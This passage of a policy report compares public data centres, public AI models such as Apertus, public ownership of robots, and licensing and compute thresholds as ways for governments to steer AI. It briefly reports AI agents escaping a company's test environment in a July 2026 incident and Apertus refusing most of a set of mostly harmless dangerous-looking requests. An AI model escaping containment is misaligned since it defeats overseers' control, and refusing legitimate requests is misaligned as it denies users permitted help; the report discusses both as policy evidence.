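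| Pause a training run | No | Yes, by stopping the job | Yes, while the run still needs the data |
| Protect a model's weights | Yes, through security standards | Yes, but not reliably against the most skilled attackers | Yes, if the weights stay inside |
| Limit internal AI research | No | Yes, for work on that machine | No |
| Choose which work to replace | Hardly | In part, by choosing projects | In part, by limiting uses |
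| Reach foreign and open-weight models | No | Can only set terms for models trained there | Same as a public data centre |

A public data centre gives a government much more control over training than shares with a golden veto, because the operator can act without waiting for the company to report a problem. The operator also controls the network connection. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents got out of the company's test environment. An outside operator with its own limits on traffic would have been a second barrier, though the agents might have got past that too. But a government has this control only over developers who use its data centre.

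### How much compute would a government need?

Public machines are far smaller than the largest private ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, ranked Elon Musk's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). In the November 2025 TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest machines, El Capitan, the American supercomputer used for nuclear weapons research, drew about 30 MW, about a thirtieth as much, and JUPITER drew about 16 MW, a sixtieth. Solstice's 100,000 chips would need 150–200 MW, or about a fifth of Colossus 2's power, assuming roughly 1.5 to 2 kW per chip including cooling. Some governments may also have large machines that they don't disclose.

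Catching up would be expensive. If the $100 billion for Paducah covers the chips as well as the buildings and power plants, 1.8 GW costs about $56 million per megawatt. At that price, matching Colossus 2 would cost about $53 billion, and the UK's sovereign AI venture fund, at around $675 million, would pay for 12 MW.

Owning one equally large machine wouldn't let a government stop developers from going elsewhere. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity, customers want 90 of them, and one lab needs 15 for its next model. A government owns 20 units and refuses to serve the lab. The lab rents from a private company instead, the customers who would have used that capacity move to the government's machines, and everyone still gets the computing they want.

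To shut the lab out, the government would have to leave fewer than 15 units privately owned, so it would need more than 85% of all capacity. In general, its share must exceed 100% minus the share the lab needs. Only an owner with more than 95% of the world's capacity could shut out a lab that needs 5%. No public owner is close to that, and reaching it would mean nationalising most of the industry in several countries at once.

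If the government switched off its 20 units, the remaining 80 wouldn't cover the 90 that customers want. Frontier labs can outbid universities and small companies, so a general cut in compute would probably hurt those smaller users first, and they are the wrong target.

The government would have more influence in the short run, because companies sign contracts for computing power well in advance. If private owners had already committed 70 of their 80 units for the coming year, only 10 would be free, too few for the lab. A government with just 20% of capacity could then delay the lab until those contracts ended, or make it accept testing in return for computing power. A public computing programme of realistic size could probably achieve no more than this, and only with labs that rent. Google, Meta and Musk's xAI own large data centres, and xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in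 122 days.

Land is the only asset the American government supplies at frontier scale. The three projects at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River would have 12.8 GW of combined capacity, more than 13 times that of Colossus 2. But Paducah won't be finished until 2031, and private companies will own the machines at all three sites. In July 2026, the government still hadn't agreed the final documents for Paducah or Savannah River, so it could still have asked for the security and testing terms it had dropped a year earlier.

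## Would a publicly built model change what private companies build?

A government can compete with AI companies instead of owning or hosting them. It can pay public institutions to build a model and offer it to everyone, while private companies remain free to sell their own. Supporters of such a public option expect companies to improve their prices and practices to avoid losing users to it.

### The argument for a public option

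The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued for publicly built models in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), ten days before Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4825, his bill to take half of each large AI company. They share the senator's aims of spreading AI's wealth and giving the public a say, but would pursue them separately. They would raise the money through taxes, such as an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, and give the public a say through models that federal or state institutions build and run under democratic control. They prefer this to shareholdings because a government that profits when AI companies grow has a reason to protect them.

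*Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, an essay on Schneier's website, describes the public model as a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match or exceed. The government would make the design choices for its own model, such as whether to train on copyrighted works, how to ration access when demand exceeds computing capacity, and on what terms police forces or hospitals could use it.

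A government that builds a model certainly gets to make those choices. Whether private companies would then change theirs is much less certain.

### Competing against a yardstick

In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer, who later argued against state ownership, considers a regulator that has to set prices for local monopolies without knowing how far they could cut their costs. If the regulator pays each firm whatever that firm spends, no firm gains by spending less. Shleifer proposes paying each firm the average cost of the others instead.

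Suppose two water companies are each paid, per customer, what the other spends, so neither can raise its own price by being wasteful. Both spend $10 per customer until one finds a way to spend $8. That company still receives $10 and keeps $2, while the other receives only $8 and loses $2 per customer until it catches up. Once both spend $8, customers pay $8.

The scheme works only if the firms are similar or the regulator can adjust for their differences. The regulator must also be willing to let an inefficient firm lose money. Since firms respond only to what the regulator compares, they may cut costs by lowering quality that nobody measures.

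Nobody sets AI companies' prices this way, so a public model would have to put pressure on them by other means. Customers could switch to it, or officials could use it as evidence of what companies can do.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Franklin Roosevelt applied the same idea to electricity in a 1932 campaign speech, promising that federal power projects would serve as a "national yardstick" against overcharging. The following year, Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold their power. Its initial household rate was 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours and less after that, when the average American household paid about 5.5 cents.

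Towns could act on the comparison by setting up their own distribution systems and buying power from the TVA, so a private company risked losing all its customers in a town at once. Commonwealth & Southern, the main private power company in the region, cut its rates during the 1930s. In 1939 it sold its Tennessee business to the TVA and local public systems.

It is hard to say how much of the price cut the TVA caused. Household prices fell across the country, to just under 4 cents by 1940, and Congress and state regulators were also tightening their control of private utilities. In a 2017 study of more than 15,000 local markets, the economists Carl Kitchens and Taylor Jaworski found that, for typical levels of use, the price gap between public and private suppliers was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940. Private firms matching the yardstick could explain this, but so could other forces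 pushing all prices down.

Private utilities complained that the TVA was an unfair yardstick. It paid no federal income tax, borrowed cheaply and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. A public AI model running on a state supercomputer would invite the same complaint.

The TVA had an advantage that a public AI model lacks. Customers needed to compare only prices, because a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it.

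### Apertus

Sanders and Schneier give the Swiss model Apertus as their example. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) on the centre's Alps machine. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe unusually strict rules for the training data:

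- Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. The team checked these files in January 2025 for up to a million of the largest English-language sites and a million others. If a site had opted out, they also deleted the pages that earlier web crawls had collected from it, going back to 2013.
- They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers in most of the data, and used only code with permissive licences.
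- In nine languages, they removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.
- During training, the model skipped about 2% of the text when learning to predict the next word, which makes it much harder for it to memorise whole passages.

Honouring the opt-outs removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If a company tells a regulator that honouring opt-outs is impossible, the regulator can point out that a university team did it. But the team did not ask sites for permission, and used a site's pages if they could not read a robots.txt file there.

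The finished dataset contained 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. Training the larger model took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the 10²⁵ threshold at which S. 4825 would count a model. The main run used around 6 million hours of chip time.

The team published the weights, code, data recipes and intermediate versions, so outsiders can check or repeat each step. In *Apertus* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave the model's public summary of its training data 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, the highest scores among the summaries in the lab's initial research.

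On most tests, Apertus was well behind private models of its time. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B came out about four months earlier and is less than half the size of the larger Apertus model. It scored 84% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Apertus scored 70%. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B scored 69% and Apertus 31%. Apertus was slightly ahead on questions about Switzerland, with 67% against 66%. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, said the model was about two years behind the best American ones when it came out.

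### Version 1.5 and other public models

The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It can handle images and audio, takes in four times as much text at once, and has an optional mode that reasons before answering. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, compared it with other open models, two of which also had substantial public backing. EuroLLM comes from a European consortium with EU funding, and K2-V2 from a university founded by the government of Abu Dhabi. OLMo 3 is from Ai2, an American non-profit. The table shows average scores, in percent, for the versions before fine-tuning.

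| Model | Parameters | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, maths and code | Multilingual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | 44.4 | 42.6 | 52.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 47.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| EuroLLM | 22 billion | 46.6 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 48.4 | 56.7 | 49.0 |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 51.5 | 67.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 67.7 | 82.8 | 53.6 |

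Apertus improved greatly in reasoning, mathematics and code, but Alibaba's much smaller model was still more than 24 points ahead. On multilingual tasks the difference was about one point. OLMo 3 shows that a developer can publish its data and recipes without being a public body. It also beat all the publicly backed models except on multilingual tasks.

### How good does a public model have to be?

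A public model can push down the price of private models even if it is clearly worse. Suppose the best private model is worth $100 a month to a customer. A public model is worth $60 to her and costs $10, which leaves her $50 better off. The private company can then charge her no more than $50, because she would switch to the public model at any higher price.

But the public model also has to beat the customer's other alternatives. If she can run an open-weight model worth $80 to her for $10, she is $70 better off without the private company, so it can charge her at most $30. A public model that offers her no more than that $70 gain doesn't lower the price further. Companies such as Alibaba already give away models that score higher than Apertus on most tests, so a public model at Apertus's level probably has little effect on prices.

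A public model could still affect companies' practices if it offers something theirs don't. Suppose the customer would pay an extra $30 a month for a model whose training data she can inspect, and only the public model allows this. The public model is now worth $90 to her and leaves her $80 better off. If the private company charges everyone $25, its model leaves her $75 better off, so she switches. The company could win her back by publishing its data. If publishing cost $2.5 million a month, the company would break even by keeping 100,000 customers like her who would otherwise leave.

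The public model therefore has to be good enough at the tasks where people care about the practice. One such task for Apertus is translating confidential documents. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents, and Artificialy adapted the smaller version for this, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The canton's migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, can now translate them without sending them to a commercial provider.

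### What it would cost to keep up

At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the 6 million chip-hours for the larger Apertus model would cost about $15 million. If a frontier model needed 10²⁷ operations, it would take almost 150 times as much computing. At the same cost per operation, one training run would cost about $2.2 billion. That is roughly what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital projects in a day, and more than three times the size of the UK's sovereign AI venture fund.

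Newer chips would lower the cost, but staff, experiments and failed runs would add to it. Serving the model to millions of people, which a public option must do to take customers from private companies, would add more. Those companies would also have improved their own models by the time the public one was ready, so the government would have to pay for a new model every year or so. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Swissinfo reports some debate over whether it should.

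A public body could save most of this money by adapting an open-weight model from a private company. But it wouldn't know what data the model had been trained on, and couldn't show that careful data practices are compatible with good performance.

### Users, buyers and the companies' response

By its first anniversary, Apertus had passed four million downloads. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred versions others had derived from it. AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages because it needed to know exactly what data had gone into the model. Journalists at Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to CSCS (2026).

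These are mostly specialised uses, and downloads don't show how many people use a model regularly. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 better than the first but still behind commercial models at keeping answers faithful to the sources. Liip hasn't used Apertus for clients.

Public buyers could apply more pressure than individual users. A government could refuse to buy any model whose developer ignores opt-outs or hides its training data. It could do this without its own model, but having one makes the threat more believable because officials have something to use if every company refuses to comply. Towns that could buy power from the TVA had a similar fallback. The threat works only for jobs the public model can do, which at present would include translation but probably not complex programming.

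No private AI company has publicly credited Apertus with a change in its prices, data practices or release plans, and Swissinfo reported no such change in its review of the model's first year. Some companies have started to publish summaries of their training data, but EU law has required this for new general-purpose models since August 2025, a month before Apertus came out.

The lack of response from private companies is weak evidence against the public option, because Apertus has never tried to be a full public option. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Sanders and Schneier concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. They call the project nascent and base their case for it on its transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules.

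### Safety and the six decisions

A public developer decides everything about its own model, including when to release it. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the team removed the safety refusals from copies of each candidate to see what a malicious user could get from it, and gave outside evaluators access to them. Xu and colleagues write that a single likely and serious risk could have blocked the release.

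This careful process hasn't made Apertus a safety standard for companies to match. In a test of harmful requests, the larger model complied 29% of the time, compared with 39% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 1.6% for a small Qwen3.5 model. The team's training against harmful answers also raised its refusals from 3% to 68% on a set of dangerous-looking requests, only a minority of which deserved a refusal. The team relies mainly on the model's limited abilities to prevent serious misuse, and that protection would disappear if a public model became as capable as the leading models.

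Apertus is most useful as a comparison because everything about it is public, including its weights. Publishing a frontier model's weights would be much riskier, but keeping them secret would remove much of the transparency that companies are supposed to match.

A strong public model might also make companies less willing to wait. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding a third team to a two-team race can raise the risk of disaster from zero to a third. A public developer that refused to rush would reduce its own part of that risk, but private companies might still cut their testing to stay ahead of it. A public model also wouldn't give the government any power over private companies' training runs or internal research, and it would add another open-weight model to those that no one can control.

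The public model's builders don't control which work it replaces either, because anyone can download it. The canton of Ticino decided to automate the translation of its documents, and it would have faced the same choice with a private model.

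## What does owning the robots let a government decide?

Decisions about robots are split between maker and buyer, much as they were between the builders of Apertus and the canton of Ticino. The maker decides what a robot can do, while the buyer decides where it works, how soon it arrives and what happens to the people who did the job before. A government can make the buyer's decisions by buying robots for its own services, or the maker's by owning the companies that build them.

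### Buying the robot and owning its maker

Even the maker's side often involves several companies. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), describe robots for which one company makes the body, another supplies the AI model, a third runs the model on its servers and a fourth installs the machine. They advise finding out who chooses the model, who sets the actions the robot may take, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the records that would explain an accident. Owning the machine doesn't settle any of this, so a hospital could own a robot that its supplier can reprogram remotely.

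| Decision | Public body that buys robots | Public body that controls the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Where robots work and how fast they arrive | Yes, in its own services | Only by refusing or delaying sales |
| What happens to the staff | Yes | No |
| Which tasks the robot can do | Only by choosing among products or ordering a special one | Yes |
| Remote updates and shutdown | Only if the contract provides for it | Yes, unless the model's supplier controls them |
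| Robots in other workplaces | No | Yes, through the design |

Of the six decisions, buying robots mainly affects the one about which human work to replace. A public body can also keep a foreign or open-weight model off its own machines, but it gains no say over anyone's training runs or releases. S. 4825 would reach only the last column, because it covers robot makers and not robot users.

### Line 1 of the Paris Métro

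RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris Métro, converted its oldest and busiest line to driverless trains without a long closure. Its board and the regional transport authority approved the project in 2004, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *L'opération d'automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012). Automatic trains began to share the track with driven ones in November 2011 and replaced them completely at the end of 2012.

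RATP funded the €600 million project itself. It estimated that this was only 4%, or about €23 million, more than it would otherwise have had to invest, according to ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today*. RATP needed to renew the line's ageing signalling anyway, so the estimate depends on how much of the work it counted as renewal. *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line* (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012) reports that RATP expected to cut the cost of running each carriage by 30% and to recover the added investment in under ten years.

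RATP signed an agreement with its staff in 2007, the year heavy construction began. Fourtune and colleagues, who presented the project for RATP, write that the company would go ahead only once it had resolved the staffing issues. By February 2012 it had negotiated three agreements and two amendments, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012). Drivers were to move to other lines as the automatic trains arrived. By then, 95% of the drivers still on Line 1 had qualified recently, which probably made them easier to move. RATP also added 42 operations supervisors and 16 line assistants, and gave newly qualified supervisors 144 days of training.

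The transport authority could have required much of this from a private operator by writing retraining and a guaranteed job for every driver into an operating contract. Line 1 itself began under an operating contract, which the city awarded in 1898 to the company that later became part of RATP. But a private operator with only one line would have had no other trains for its drivers to drive. RATP had a whole network, and the authority let it recover its investment from Line 1's savings until 2039. RATP also planned, financed, built and ran the project itself, so it avoided contract disputes between builders and operators. That supports Grossman and Hart's case for ownership when nobody can foresee every problem.

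RATP counted some benefits that a private operator might have ignored. *La automatización de la línea 1 del Metro de París* (Martinet, 2006) gives RATP's forecast that automating Line 1 would save each passenger 42 seconds per journey, or about 8,500 hours a day across 725,000 daily passengers. But public ownership didn't make RATP slow to replace drivers. According to École de Paris du management, it had already worked with the French manufacturer Matra on Line 14, the first trial of driverless trains on a major line in a big city. RATP's orders therefore helped the industry learn to build driverless trains.

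### Pier 400 in Los Angeles

The city of Los Angeles owns the land under Pier 400, the largest terminal in its port, and leases it to APM Terminals, part of the Danish shipping group Maersk. In 2018, APM Terminals applied for a permit to install charging stations, antennas, barriers and other equipment for the driverless, battery-powered container carriers it wanted to buy. The dockworkers' union estimated that the project could eliminate up to 500 jobs and appealed against the permit in February 2019.

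The works would cost the company only about $1.5 million, according to APM Terminals' *Appeal of Level I Coastal Development Permit No. 18-25* (2019). The company also argued that job losses weren't a legal ground for refusal. Klesges (2019), in *Council File 19-0688*, records that the harbour commissioners, who govern the port, had to decide whether the permit was consistent with the port's master plan and the California Coastal Act. The city had in effect already chosen automation before anyone asked it to protect the drivers, since under the master plan the port was supposed to encourage tenants to adopt automated container technology. One reason was that using land more efficiently would reduce the need to dredge and fill for new ports.

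The commissioners rejected the appeal on 20 June. Their president, Jaime Lee, cast the deciding vote and said that the permit process did not require job creation, according to FreightWaves' *APM gets Los Angeles port's okay to go ahead on automation plan*. Eight days later, the city council took over the case and overturned the decision. Maersk replied that its lease and union contract already allowed it to automate without a permit, as FreightWaves' *Los Angeles City Council votes down Maersk's automation plans* reports. The commissioners then approved the permit again, by three votes to two (*APM wins, yet again, approval on Pier 400 automation project*).

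Mayor Eric Garcetti had been mediating between the company and the union since April, and they settled in July. The first phase of automation went ahead. In return, APM Terminals agreed to postpone further automation projects until at least July 2022, and the employers' association agreed to a training programme for up to 900 dockworkers and mechanics, according to Port of Los Angeles' *Mayor Garcetti and Councilmember Buscaino Announce Agreement Between ILWU, APMT, and PMA* (2019).

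The city used its regulatory power over permits to obtain these concessions from a private owner, without using its rights as landlord. A government can require a coastal permit for private land too. To use its ownership, the port would have needed to negotiate a say over automation when it signed the lease. It may have had some bargaining power, since one commissioner noted that APM Terminals paid little more than half as much rent per acre as a terminal in neighbouring Long Beach.

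### When to favour tools that help workers

Neither case shows whether the public would have been better off with fewer machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showed that employers can automate too much when they pay workers more than those workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a port driver costs her employer $30 an hour, and her work would be worth $20 in her next-best job. A driverless carrier does the same work for $27. The employer saves $3 an hour, but society has spent $27 on a machine to free up labour worth $20, so it is $7 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that displace workers while raising productivity only a little "so-so" technologies.

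If the carrier cost $18 an hour, the employer would save $12 by switching and the driver would lose $10, so society would gain $2. A government that could move money between them without waste should let the employer switch and compensate the driver. But if delivering $10 to her costs $13, because taxes discourage work or officials can't tell who lost a job to a machine, the employer's $12 saving no longer covers it.

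Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that a planner who can redistribute easily should aim for the most productive technology and share the proceeds. The harder redistribution is, the more reason there is to favour technology that raises demand for workers, especially low-paid ones. They also find that the benefit of steering eventually shrinks. If machines make most labour much less valuable, protecting wages achieves little, and the planner should rely more on redistribution.

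It isn't always obvious which tools help workers. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) proposes comparing the labour demand an AI system creates with the demand it displaces, including the effect of extra spending from higher productivity. If a robot lets hospital cleaners work 50% faster, the hospital needs a third fewer hours for the same amount of cleaning, even though the robot replaces nobody outright. The hours stay the same only if the hospital cleans 50% more.

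A public hospital can choose that outcome, because it decides both how much cleaning to do and which robots to buy. It could also compare the robot's cost with the $20 that a worker's time is worth elsewhere, instead of the $30 it pays for that time. A private employer would need a rule or a tax to make it do so. But the $30 comes out of the hospital's budget, so its managers have the same reason to switch to robots as a private employer. They would use the $20 figure only if the government told them to and paid the difference.

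### Training robots with public money in China

China's government is trying to influence what robots can do, as well as where they work. Robots that handle objects need recordings of movement, touch and force, which are scarce online. Since 2024, companies and local governments have built centres to make these recordings, where people operate robots or wear sensors while folding clothes, sorting parts or wiping tables. CAICT's *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a survey by a state research institute with industry partners, counted more than 70 centres in operation at the end of June 2026 and another 46 planned or under construction.

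Some robot data training centres belong to companies that need data for their own robots. At others, the government supplies land, money or policy support, and companies or research institutes usually build and run the centre. Beijing's Shijingshan district, for example, provides the venue, funding and help with finding tasks for its centre, and a robotics company provides the equipment and staff (Beijing Municipal Government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025)). A state-funded centre in Wuhan cost 200 million yuan, about $29 million, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026).

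Firms get the data on several different terms:

- The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics collected over 3 million entries in four months and made about a tenth of them open-source. A staff member said this approach could halve smaller firms' data costs (FreshPlaza's *Chinese robotics data centre uses fruit washing tasks to train AI models*).
- Other centres sell data by the hour. CAICT puts the price at around 100 yuan for simple recordings of people and from several hundred to more than 1,000 yuan for recordings made with robots.
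- The robot maker AgiBot supplies its collection methods to partner centres around the country, and their data flows back to it.

Ownership of the data is often unclear. According to CAICT, different parties can provide the site, the robot and the people collecting the data, and contracts don't always divide the rights between them. This discourages sales of the data and leaves a centre open to legal disputes. A local government that pays for a centre without settling who owns the data may get no say over which robots use it.

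A public funder has the best chance to steer when it chooses which tasks the robots practise. Qingdao's civil affairs bureau leads a centre with eleven kinds of care setting, where robots practise tasks such as rehabilitation exercises with disabled people. But of the centres whose tasks are public, 86% include factory work and only about a quarter include emergency or dangerous work. CAICT also complains that many centres collect data on the same few easy tasks. Local governments mainly want to attract robotics companies and support local industries, so they have little reason to ask whether a task helps workers or replaces them.

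Even if it sold every hour of data, a centre that cost 50 million yuan and produced 100,000 hours a year would take more than three years to recover its costs, CAICT estimates. Many centres will therefore depend on public money for some time, which gives their funders leverage over them. The biggest robot makers have their own centres, though, so they can avoid any conditions they dislike.

### Could a large public buyer do the favouring?

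The Chinese state also steers AI as an employer. In June 2026, the industry ministry and the commission that owns the central government's companies launched a campaign to put humanoid and similar robots into regular use by the end of the year. They aimed for more than 100 kinds of use and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000, according to Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development*.

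Provinces and central state companies list their plans on a form, Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*. Its sample entry is for ten robots that plug high-voltage test connectors into battery packs, a job that exposes workers to electric arcs. The entry requires a success rate of at least 99% and a time of at most 15 seconds per operation. The form has columns for the technical requirements and the number of robots, but none for what happens to the workers. A state that wanted to favour tools that help workers could add one and reject plans that left it blank.

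A Chinese policy document of August 2025 urges people to see AI as empowering workers instead of replacing them. *Embodied AI* (2026), from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, doubts that this matches the government's drive to automate. So far, humanoids have replaced few people. China shipped 23,000 in the first half of 2026, and fewer than 5% could do practical work on a production line, according to the manager of a data centre quoted in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. He blames a shortage of the data that centres like his produce. Ordinary industrial robots matter much more for jobs today, and China makes hundreds of thousands of them each year.

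A buyer can influence a robot's design if its order is large enough to pay for the change. Suppose a maker would have to spend $20 million to develop a robot that helps a nurse lift patients, and would earn $5,000 on each one. It would need orders for 4,000 robots to recover that cost. A hospital that buys a dozen humanoids has to choose from what is already on sale, but a national health service might be able to order enough. RATP, the Paris transport operator, had this kind of influence in 2005, when it ordered 49 automatic trains from Alstom for €474 million, with an option on ten more (EMTA's *RATP and ALSTOM sign a €474 million for the supply of metro* (2005)). Trains are made to order, so RATP could specify what it wanted.

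*Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) studied how demand and technical knowledge affect innovation in US manufacturing, using trade between industries and citations between their patents. Growth in technical knowledge led to more innovation and larger markets, but tended to save labour. Growth in customer demand didn't lead to more innovation, though it tended to have the opposite effect on labour. The study measured demand across whole industries, not the effect of one buyer with a detailed specification, so it offers little evidence of what a health service could achieve. But the results suggest that a government which paid only for research and training data might speed up the replacement of workers. To get robots that help nurses, it would probably also have to promise to buy them.

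## How does ownership compare with licensing and compute-based rules?

A hospital that buys robots has no say over the robots in other hospitals, and a public data centre can set terms only for its own customers. A law can bind every company that operates or sells in a country, whoever owns it. The economic argument for ownership was that lawmakers can't foresee every decision, so the owner makes the decisions the law doesn't cover. But lawmakers can also give officials wide discretion. In June 2026, US officials used such discretion to hold back models made by two AI companies in which the government owned no shares.

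### How a licence works

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take licences away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. The usual argument for licensing is that developers know more about their models than officials do, so they should have to prove that a model is safe. Another is that some mistakes, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, can't be reversed.

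A licensing law has to settle what triggers the need for a licence, what the applicant must show, who can refuse, and what the holder must do afterwards. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, an outline that she released in October 2026 but hasn't introduced as a bill, borrows its answers from the rules for national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the main terms:

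- Trigger: a company would need a charter to operate at all, and separate federal approval to release a high-risk system.
- Proof: high-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities.
- Decision: Congress would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest.
- Afterwards: executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and companies would need a new approval every ten years.

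The outline doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't clear who would have to apply. Asking Congress to vote on each large company would also invite heavy lobbying.

Licensing differs from most other rules because a company cannot go ahead until officials approve, whereas under a law that only lets officials object, it can go ahead unless they do. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill of the second kind with members of Congress. Officials could block a model only over a danger that was foreseeable in the near future and threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from bioweapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developers' control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge as well, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft therefore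 puts the burden of proof on the government, which knows less about the model than its developer does.

### Objections to licensing

Licensing can protect companies that already have licences. A $20 million application would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned in 2023 that licences would concentrate the industry. Lawmakers can exempt small companies. Anthropic's draft, for example, would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

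An exemption does not reduce the influence that large applicants have over the officials who judge them. The United States already licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to sell more of them to China. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These include 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that month. The lobbying may not have caused the approvals, but a licence is of little use if the authority approves buyers that another part of the government considers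 a threat.

Another objection, that the tests are too weak to base a decision on, doesn't defeat the case for licensing the most dangerous models. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 4 of them but also fails 10 of the 95 safe ones. The authority would delay 2.5 safe models for each dangerous one it stopped, which is worthwhile if the average dangerous model would do more than 2.5 times as much harm as the average mistaken delay. For a catastrophe, the ratio would be far higher. But one dangerous model in the example would still get a licence, and its developer and customers may take less care because it passed.

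Regulators can also be slow. The US drug regulator aims to review a standard new medicine in about ten months, and an AI company may have replaced a model by then. Lawmakers could set a 30-day deadline, but they would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, an understaffed regulator will approve models it hasn't examined.

### Why governments regulate computing power

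Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the founding argument for compute-based rules. AI depends on data, algorithms and compute, and anyone can copy data and algorithms cheaply. Compute comes from physical machines, which gives it four useful properties:

- Detectability: a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide.
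- Excludability: a government or supplier can keep someone from using a chip much more easily than it can keep them from using an algorithm.
- Quantifiability: anyone with access to the records can count the chips and the operations they performed.
- Concentrated supply: a few companies dominate the design of the chips, their manufacture and the machines that print them.

A government can use these properties to see who is building large models, direct computing power towards some projects, and enforce its rules. Sastry and colleagues' examples include an international chip registry, reports from cloud providers, and controls that require several parties to consent to a risky training run. They also warn of dangers including threats to privacy, leaks of trade secrets and too much power in a few hands. As safeguards, they propose leaving small-scale computing alone, controlling compute in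 advance only where the risk justifies it, and reviewing the controls regularly.

A compute threshold is the simplest of these tools. A developer can calculate a training run's total operations in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, so it knows which duties it will have. But it can't predict this way whether the finished model will be good at breaking into computers. The threshold is therefore useful for choosing which models officials should examine, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

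### Cheaper training and longer thinking

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take 10²⁵ about two years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to the problem with its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models on many tests at the end of 2024. By Epoch's estimate, training V3 took about a third of 10²⁵ operations.

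Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation after training. A model that finds a working way into a computer system in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This method works wherever a program can check which attempt succeeded, as it often can in hacking and programming. The extra computation doesn't count towards a training threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that the shift towards run-time computing weakens rules that rely on training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to illustrate the wider problem, since Epoch estimated that it took less training compute than the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5.

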